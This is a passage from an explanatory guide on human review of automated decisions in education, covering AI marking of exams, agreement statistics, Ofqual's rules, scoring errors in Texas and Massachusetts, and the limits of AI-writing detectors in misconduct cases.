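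In 2016, the court held that the budget formula violated the constitutional right to due process, which protects people against arbitrary government decisions. The state agreed in a settlement the following year to develop a new system.

Formulas can be more consistent than nurses, whose decisions vary, but they treat like cases alike only if the answers capture the relevant differences and the code is correct. Neither was true in Arkansas, where the same error affected everyone with the same medical condition. A state can use a formula to find unexplained differences between nurses' decisions and still let nurses depart from it if they give written reasons.

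### Newer disputes over AI

More recent cases depend partly on whether a person or a model made the decision. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used the model nH Predict to cut off care in nursing homes and similar facilities after a hospital stay. The model predicts how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth denies using it to make coverage decisions.

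In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against the insurer but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The insurer's documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An organisation that promises human review may therefore have to show that it took place, even where no AI law requires such review. The ruling did not establish that the allegations are true.

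In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint against the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous employee seeking a promotion. She had to take a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. She says she asked for human captioning and did not get it, and that after her rejection she was advised to practise "active listening". Both companies reject the allegations, and HireVue disputes that its AI assessed her.

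Whatever its outcome, the complaint illustrates that an assessment may produce no useful information about a person unless it is adjusted for her. Reviewers can miss this problem. A manager who reads only the score would not know that she had struggled to follow the questions.

### An applicant who fits no category

In this invented case, a university uses software to prepare decisions on exam adjustments. The form has 12 categories of condition, including dyslexia, visual impairment and diabetes. A student with postural tachycardia syndrome, which makes her heart race and can cause dizziness when she is upright, chooses "other". The software finds few matching cases, returns a score of 0.18 for the standard adjustment of 25% extra time, and recommends refusal.

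An officer reads the doctor's letter before looking at the score. The letter confirms the student's condition but does not mention exams. The officer could refuse for lack of evidence, but she telephones the student and asks what happened in her last long exam. The student explains that after about 40 minutes of sitting upright she becomes too dizzy to read, and that lying down for ten minutes usually helps. She had asked for extra time because the form offered nothing else.

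Extra time would add 45 minutes to her three-hour exam, but she would spend them upright and dizzy. She needs a ten-minute break after every 40 minutes of work, with the clock stopped. With four breaks, she would be in the room for 220 minutes and still have 180 minutes to write. The officer asks the doctor to confirm that the breaks are medically sensible, and the exams office finds a room with a couch.

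The software may have been right that 25% extra time did not suit the student, but it wrongly treated ruling out one standard adjustment as the answer to her request. An officer who only checked whether the score was plausible would have made the same mistake, so the review has to start from what the student cannot do in the exam.

The officer records the fact that decided the case, the adjustment, and why she departed from the software's recommendation. She also reports the gap in the form. If 14 of this year's 60 applicants chose "other" and the software recommended refusing 12 of them, the university should have an officer reopen any of those cases that ended in a refusal. It should also replace the form's list of conditions with a question about what happens during an exam. Until it does, it should send every "other" request to an officer without having the software score it.

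## Reviewing marks, grades and misconduct findings

Software that marks written answers ranges from programs that apply rules an examiner has typed in to general language models given the mark scheme in their instructions. How a system arrives at a mark determines which errors it tends to make, and so what a human marker has to look for.

### How software marks an answer

Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, describes five main types of system:

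- **Rules.** Examiners write down which answers earn a mark, and the software applies the rules exactly.
- **Feature-based engines.** Developers choose things a computer can count, such as spelling errors or linking words, and fit a formula to essays that people have marked. An engine may use 1,500 such features.
- **Neural networks trained on marked answers.** The network finds its own patterns in the answers, and its developers cannot readily tell what they are.
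- **Fine-tuned language models.** Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and train it further on marked answers.
- **Prompted language models.** A general model receives the mark scheme, the answer and perhaps a few marked examples, and returns a mark. Nobody trains it for the particular question.

Suppose a feature-based engine predicts an essay's mark as 1 + 0.004 × words + 0.3 × linking words − 0.2 × spelling errors. An essay with 400 words, five linking words and four spelling errors gets 1 + 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.8 = 3.3, which rounds to 3. If the student adds 100 words of padding, the result is 3.7, which rounds to 4. Including length may have made the formula match human marks better, because good essays are often longer, but length earns no credit under the mark scheme.

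Exam boards in England rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so they have no marked answers to train a model on. This makes prompted language models especially attractive to them. But Williamson cites research in which engines trained for one essay question tended to outperform general ones.

For short factual answers, an exam board can also use software to find answers that match one a person has already marked and give them the same mark. This works well when the marks depend on particular concepts, such as the name of the gas that plants absorb, but less well when students can express a correct answer in many ways that nobody predicted.

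### Why the same answer can get different marks

Rules, feature-based engines and ordinary trained networks give identical text the same mark every time, but language models may not, because they usually choose their words partly at random and providers may update them without telling customers. Changing an answer in ways a person would consider trivial can also change the mark.

Developers can make a language model's output less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but this does not always make its marks more consistent. Williamson describes a study in which a lower temperature made some models' marks more variable for some groups of students, and the researchers could not explain why. A language model may also return a punctuation mark instead of a number.

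A university can measure this variation by marking the same 200 scripts five times on one model version. If 30 scripts pass in some runs and fail in others, those students' results depend partly on which run the university used. Taking the median of the five marks would reduce the random variation but would not correct an error that repeats in every run, such as giving every unusual argument two marks too few.

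### Classroom feedback and marks that decide progression

A student who gets a wrong comment from marking software on a draft can ask her teacher about it and still improve the essay. If the same software awards the final mark, an error may lose her a university place. Several studies in Williamson's review found language models acceptable for classroom feedback and other low-stakes tasks but not for high-stakes exams. In one, GPT-4 matched expert markers on short-answer questions without special training, but the researchers still recommended it only for low-stakes use.

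A tool's purpose can change without any change to the software. A teacher may start by using it to comment on practice essays, then record its scores in a spreadsheet and later use them to decide who moves up a set. The school should treat the scores as consequential, and test them accordingly, as soon as it plans to use them for such decisions. Students also need to know which of their work counts towards those decisions.

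### Measuring agreement between markers

The usual measure of agreement between two markers is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares their disagreement with the amount that chance would produce, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w* × *O*) / (Σ *w* × *E*)

For each possible pair of marks, *O* is the number of essays that received that pair. *E* is the number to expect by chance if each marker gave out the same marks overall but without any connection to the other's. The weight *w* is the square of the difference between the two marks, so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. (Some versions divide every weight by the same constant, which does not affect the result.)

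Suppose a lecturer and a marking tool each give 100 essays a mark of 1, 2 or 3:

| | Tool gives 1 | Tool gives 2 | Tool gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lecturer gives 1** | 18 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| **Lecturer gives 2** | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| **Lecturer gives 3** | 2 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They differ by one mark on 30 essays and by two marks on four. The weighted observed disagreement is therefore 30 × 1 + 4 × 4, or 46.

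The chance figure for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. By chance, 50 essays would differ by one mark and 12.5 by two, so the weighted chance disagreement is 50 × 1 + 12.5 × 4, or 100. Kappa is 1 − 46/100, or 0.54. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The 66% exact agreement between the lecturer and the tool is less impressive than it may sound beside the kappa of 0.54. A tool that gave every essay a 2 would agree with this lecturer on 50% of the essays without distinguishing good ones from bad, and its kappa would be 0.

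In 2012, researchers at the US testing organisation ETS suggested that software marking alongside a person should have a kappa of at least 0.70, and that its agreement with a human marker should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. If two lecturers reached 0.62 on these essays, the tool would meet the second condition but fail the first. According to later ETS guidance, no single threshold suits every exam.

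Kappa does not depend on where the pass mark is. If students need a 2 to pass, the tool in the example fails seven students the lecturer passed and passes seven she failed. The university should report those 14 changed results alongside the kappa, because failing affects a student much more than a change from 2 to 3.

### Why agreement does not prove that the marks are valid

Williamson cites experts who warn that human and machine marks can be highly correlated even when people and machines focus on different features of an essay. In the padding example, length might predict human marks well until students learn that it earns credit.

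Tests with deliberately odd answers can expose the difference. In one comparison Williamson describes, engines built on the language model BERT gave essays with shuffled words, fluent nonsense and essays on the wrong topic higher marks than an older type of engine did. A university could make two copies of each of 50 good scripts, shuffle the sentences in one and repeat a paragraph in the other, and check whether the marks fall as they should.

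Human marks are also an imperfect standard. If lecturers mark clumsy English too harshly in a history exam, software trained on their marks may learn to do the same, and a high kappa would then show that it had copied the fault. Individual markers' habits may partly cancel out across thousands of scripts, but the software would apply its bias to all of them.

An overall average can hide bias against one group of students. If software gives 900 students an average of 0.1 marks too many and 100 students with dyslexia an average of 0.9 marks too few, the average error across all 1,000 students is zero.

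In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by American school students without showing it any marked examples. It gave all groups lower marks than human markers did, by about 0.9 points on a six-point scale for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students. Adding 0.9 points to every mark would have roughly closed the gap for the first three groups but left Asian American students about 0.2 points below their human marks. Williamson reports that Johnson and Zhang could not tell which aspects of the essays caused the difference. Newer models may do better or worse, so the result is a reason to test for group differences but does not show how large they are today.

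A language model may give a plausible justification for a mark that does not match how it produced the mark, so its explanation does not settle whether the mark is valid. A lecturer reviewing a contested mark should therefore mark the script afresh, using the mark scheme, before reading the software's explanation.

Good evidence that AI marking is valid for an exam has to come from that exam. Williamson concludes that current research does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Some researchers go further and recommend checking the software on each new exam paper, although they accept that the human marking this requires would use up much of the saving.

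### What Ofqual permits

Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, including GCSEs (usually taken at 16) and A levels (usually taken at 18), but not university degrees. In September 2023, it told all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark these qualifications, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. According to Ofqual (2024), this is because the rules require human judgement in marking decisions and because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair.

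The first reason follows from the wording of the rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The awarding body adds that the ban covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. The ban does not cover software that only applies a marking grid that people have fixed in advance, because Ofqual does not count such software as AI.

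Ofqual also requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. This rule would be difficult for a language model to meet even if the definition of an assessor changed. An exam board can feed the whole answer into a model but, as Williamson points out, it would need further evidence that the model had not based the mark on the first half alone.

Ofqual published Williamson's paper in January 2026. In its post introducing the paper, *Using AI in marking* (2026), the regulator describes AI as promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". The chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that week that AI could, for example, check for unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*.

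On 16 July 2026, Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy on AI with an updated version that sets out how it will enable safe innovation and growth, keep its rules proportionate and continue to manage risks. Ofqual said in its announcement that its approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduces the announcement in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

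An argument began that November over whether teachers should use chatbots to help mark coursework. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, had issued guidance allowing it. *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, quotes Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, who objects that general chatbots are not assessment tools and that teachers have had no training in marking with them. The council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, and Ofqual repeated that it cannot be the only marker in any regulated assessment.

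Under these limits, a teacher can still see a chatbot's mark of 17 out of 25, read the work quickly and enter 17, with the usual risk of automation bias. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide for colleges that mark their own students' work, states that assessors remain fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give. A teacher can protect herself and her students by recording her own mark before she sees the chatbot's.

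### The case for wider use

The e-Assessment Association, a membership body that includes exam organisations and technology companies, wants exam boards to move faster on AI. It argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that assessment has never depended on a single human judgement. Exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical checks because examiners get tired, disagree and become stricter or more lenient over time. The association thinks AI should be judged on whether it can make this whole process fairer and more accurate, not on whether it is perfect.

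The association cites as evidence a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent low-confidence answers to people. It does not name the project or say whether "agreement" means an identical mark or one within a tolerance. If the project covered 50,000 answers, the AI could have disagreed with the human mark on up to 4,500. Whether that is good depends on how often two examiners would have differed on the same answers, how large the AI's differences were, and how many of the answers it disagreed on were sent to people.

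A related argument is that critics hold AI to a double standard, because examiners' reasoning is also hidden and the reasons they state may not be the real ones. Williamson reports a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who accepts that individual people are opaque but points out that institutions use procedures to limit individuals' errors. In an exam board, these include shared training, agreed sample marks and senior examiners who can stop someone from marking. The fair comparison is therefore between whole systems, including their checks.

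This reply is compatible with AI marking, because an exam board could build procedures around software too. But the board cannot justify poorly supervised software by pointing to the faults of unsupervised people. It would have to show that software and staff together produce better marks than its current system, and that a student who challenged her result could still get an understandable answer.

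Marking by software could bring results forward and make exams cheaper, which could open them to more people. But exam boards depend on thousands of teachers who learn the standard by marking each summer and take that knowledge back to their classrooms. If software did most of the marking, fewer teachers would have this experience, and exam boards might struggle to find competent markers when the software failed.

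### Where to put the human marker

A person can have four different roles in a system that uses AI marks:

| Human role | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First marker** | A person marks every script, the software marks it separately, and a senior examiner settles large differences | The software cannot influence the first mark | No saving on first marking, and errors that both make go unnoticed |
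| **Second marker** | The software marks first, and a person checks every mark | A person sees every script | The person may stay too close to the software's mark, and a proper check saves little time |
| **Marker of low-confidence answers** | The software keeps its own mark unless its confidence is low or the answer is unusual | Staff time goes to doubtful answers | Confident errors remain, and students may face different standards |
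| **Statistical monitor** | Specialists look at averages, spreads and sudden changes across all the marks | It can reveal a fault that affects thousands of scripts | Nobody reads most of the scripts |

The first arrangement fits Ofqual's position best, because a person marks every script. In the last two, software alone decides the marks of most students, which appears to be what Ofqual prohibits. Williamson treats how much human involvement would be enough as an open regulatory question.

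Marking only the low-confidence answers by hand can be unfair. Suppose two students make the same good argument, one in conventional English and the other in an unusual style. The software marks the first essay, but an examiner marks the second because the software's score for it has low confidence. If the examiner is more generous than the software, the first student gets a lower mark because she wrote in a conventional style. An exam board can check for this by having examiners also mark a random sample of the high-confidence essays and comparing their marks with the software's.

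Random re-marking is good for estimating the error rate but poor at removing errors. Suppose software marks 10,000 essays and gets 600 wrong. If examiners re-mark a random 25%, they will see about 150 of the wrong marks. Even if they correct all of these, about 450 students keep a wrong mark. If the examiners can see the software's marks and correct only 70% of the 150, about 495 wrong marks remain.

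The exam board still knows from the sample that about 6% of the marks are wrong. If it decided beforehand that more than 2% would be unacceptable, it now has to re-mark the other 7,500 essays. At six minutes each, that takes 750 hours, so the board must have reserved examiners before the exam. Without them, it would know that about 450 students had wrong marks but not which ones.

Selecting marks for review by confidence score can work better than selecting them at random, if low scores identify doubtful marks. If the 2,500 marks with the lowest scores include 360 of the 600 errors, careful re-marking leaves 240 errors. The exam board should test on earlier scripts whether low scores predict errors.

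### Hybrid scoring in Texas

Texas introduced automated scoring for written answers in its state school tests in December 2023. An engine trained on about 3,000 human-marked answers per question gives every answer a first score. People then re-score about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scored with low confidence, those it could not recognise (for example, because they contain a lot of slang or words in another language), and a random sample to check its scoring.

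The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary human scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 in 2023, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year. It said the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because the engine scores within a fixed system and does not learn from one answer to the next.

The figure of 450 remaining errors does not apply to Texas, because Texas selects part of its quarter by confidence. The number left there depends on how many of the engine's errors are among the answers sent to people, and on how many of those the scorers correct. Parents therefore learn little about how accurate the scores are from being told that a quarter of answers go to humans.

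School districts can also request a re-score. In 2024, Dallas's school district asked for about 4,600 tests to be re-scored, and more than 40% came back with a higher score. As with appeals against removed posts, that rate can't be applied to the other tests, because teachers had picked out ones that looked too low. But the engine was wrong, or at least harsher than a human scorer, on many tests that its own routing had not corrected. Students in districts without the staff or money to look for such cases would have kept the lower scores.

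### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, a primary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, reading her third-grade pupils' state test essays, noticed that some scores did not fit the work. She told her principal, who alerted the district. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then read about 1,000 essays. She found one that got zero when it deserved six out of seven points, and others that had lost a point for quoting the reading passage without quotation marks.

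The district reported the problem to the state's education department. The testing contractor, Cognia, identified about 1,400 wrongly scored essays and re-scored them. The department notified 145 districts and corrected the data in August, before the final results. It attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue.

The state already had people give 10% of the AI-scored essays a second reading. If that sample was random and included the faulty batch, it would have contained about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. Among all the state's second readings, 140 disagreements could easily look like ordinary differences between markers. An alert for large differences, such as zero against six, would have been more likely to reveal the fault than an average agreement rate.

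The process worked in Massachusetts because schools could read the essays themselves and had a period to report problems after receiving preliminary results. With only a list of scores, a teacher might have concluded that her pupils had had a bad day. The correction also covered districts that had not complained. But the discovery depended on a teacher reading essays during her summer holiday, and states cannot rely on that happening.

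### What an AI-writing detector can prove

An AI detector estimates whether a text resembles the output of a language model. The meaning of its score can vary between detectors. In Turnitin's widely used detector, a score of 80% means that the software classifies about 80% of the text it analysed as AI-generated, not that the student is 80% likely to have cheated.

Error rates vary greatly between detectors and between writers. Turnitin has claimed that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of fully human documents, and has accepted that it misses some AI text to keep that figure low. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors of that kind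 judged text by how predictable its wording was, and people writing in a second language often use more predictable words.

Some detectors have improved since then. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector in their test made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while a free one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. A university therefore needs to know how its own detector performs on the kind of writing its students produce. Even a good result may not last, since Bauckham expects detection to become harder as AI leaves fewer signs of its use, according to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face 'life-altering' penalties, Ofqual says*.

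The earlier arithmetic for rare violations also applies to accusations. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, and 500 of them contain AI text that the rules forbid. A detector that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 400 correct flags and 95 false ones, so almost one in five flagged students is innocent. If it wrongly flags 4% of the others, it produces 380 false flags, and nearly half of the flagged students are innocent.

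The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. If each honest essay has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a student who writes 24 essays has a 21% chance of at least one false flag. The flags are probably not independent, because a student whose natural style triggers the detector may trigger it repeatedly. A panel that treats her third flag as strong confirmation of the first two may be counting the same error three times.

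Even a correct score from an AI detector cannot establish misconduct by itself, because it does not show whether the course allowed students to use AI for translation or editing, or whether the student understood the rule. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), which creates no new rules, advises awarding organisations to treat such tools as sources of evidence, not as "sole determinants", and to consider their false positives and false negatives.

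Proven cases of plagiarism involving AI are rare in English schools. Ofqual recorded 100 in GCSEs, AS levels and A levels in summer 2025, up from 85 the year before, according to LBC. These figures include only cases that schools and exam boards could prove, so the true number may be much higher. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, Bauckham writes that it is increasingly difficult to establish reliably who wrote extended, unsupervised work. Ofqual plans to propose changes to A level history and English coursework. If assessors cannot find out who wrote an essay, changing the assessment may be fairer than lowering the standard of proof.

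### The Australian Catholic University cases

In October 2025, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded almost 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Many involved Turnitin's detector. Students said they had to hand over notes and internet search histories to show that they had written their own work. One nursing student waited months for the university to clear her, and her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

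The university said the figures were substantially overstated. It also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

A rule that a score alone cannot prove misconduct is sound, but it protects students only at the end of the process. The nursing student may have lost a job because of her case, even though it ended in her favour. A university should therefore apply the rule before it opens a formal case. A lecturer could spend 20 minutes checking the references and talking to the student, and refer the case only if something besides the score supports it. The university should also release the student's unrelated results during an investigation and set a deadline for finishing it.

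### How complaints bodies examine these findings

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA examines whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision on the evidence. It does not mark work or decide for itself whether a student cheated. Under its guidance on disciplinary cases, the university must prove misconduct, normally on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

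In July 2025, the OIA published summaries of complaints about AI, some of which it upheld. A university's decision is easier to defend when it explains the academic reasons for its suspicion and considers the student's answer to them. It is harder to defend when the panel relies heavily on a detector without addressing its limits, or doesn't tell the student the case against her. The outcome therefore depends largely on the panel's records, and a student may win her complaint even though nobody has established who wrote the essay.

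When the university bears the burden of proof, a student's inability to prove that she wrote the work is not a sufficient reason for a misconduct finding. Many honest students keep no drafts, and some write by hand or in a program that does not save earlier versions.

### What a reviewer needs besides the score

Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against cheating with AI, because they can tell when coursework does not match earlier work. That knowledge is useful in a class of 25. A university lecturer with 300 students may never have read anything else by the student in question, and will have to look for other evidence. Each kind can have an innocent explanation:

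| Evidence | What it may show | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| References to works that do not exist | The text came from a language model that invented its sources | Whether the student copied a faulty reference from somewhere else |
| A version history in which 1,500 words appear at once | The student wrote or obtained the text elsewhere | Whether she has a draft in another program |
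| A sharp difference from earlier work | Someone or something else may have written it | Whether she had tutoring, more time or permitted help with her English |
| An inability to explain the argument | She may not have done the thinking | Whether anxiety, disability, language or the time that has passed affected her answers |
| Her own account of using an AI tool | She used it in the way she describes | What the written rules for that assignment allowed |

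As in any other review, the reviewer should read the essay and the assignment's rules before looking at the detector's score. The student should see all the evidence, including the score and an explanation of its limits, early enough to prepare an answer. Any interview questions should be about the work, such as why she chose one source over another, and she should have access to her usual disability support during the interview. Someone other than the lecturer who reported her should decide the case.

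Suppose an AI detector gives a student's 2,000-word history essay a score of 84%. The lecturer finds that every reference exists, but two do not support the claims they are cited for. The file history shows that the student worked on the essay in nine sessions over 12 days and pasted in a 180-word paragraph on the last evening. In an interview, she explains her argument well and says she wrote that paragraph in her first language and translated it with an AI tool. The course rules forbid AI "for writing" and do not mention translation.

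The panel has good evidence that the student wrote most of the essay and that an AI tool produced the English wording of one paragraph, but it lacks good evidence that she broke a rule she could have understood. It should dismiss the allegation, let the lecturer deduct marks for the two unsupported claims under the ordinary mark scheme, and ask the department to state whether students may use AI for translation.
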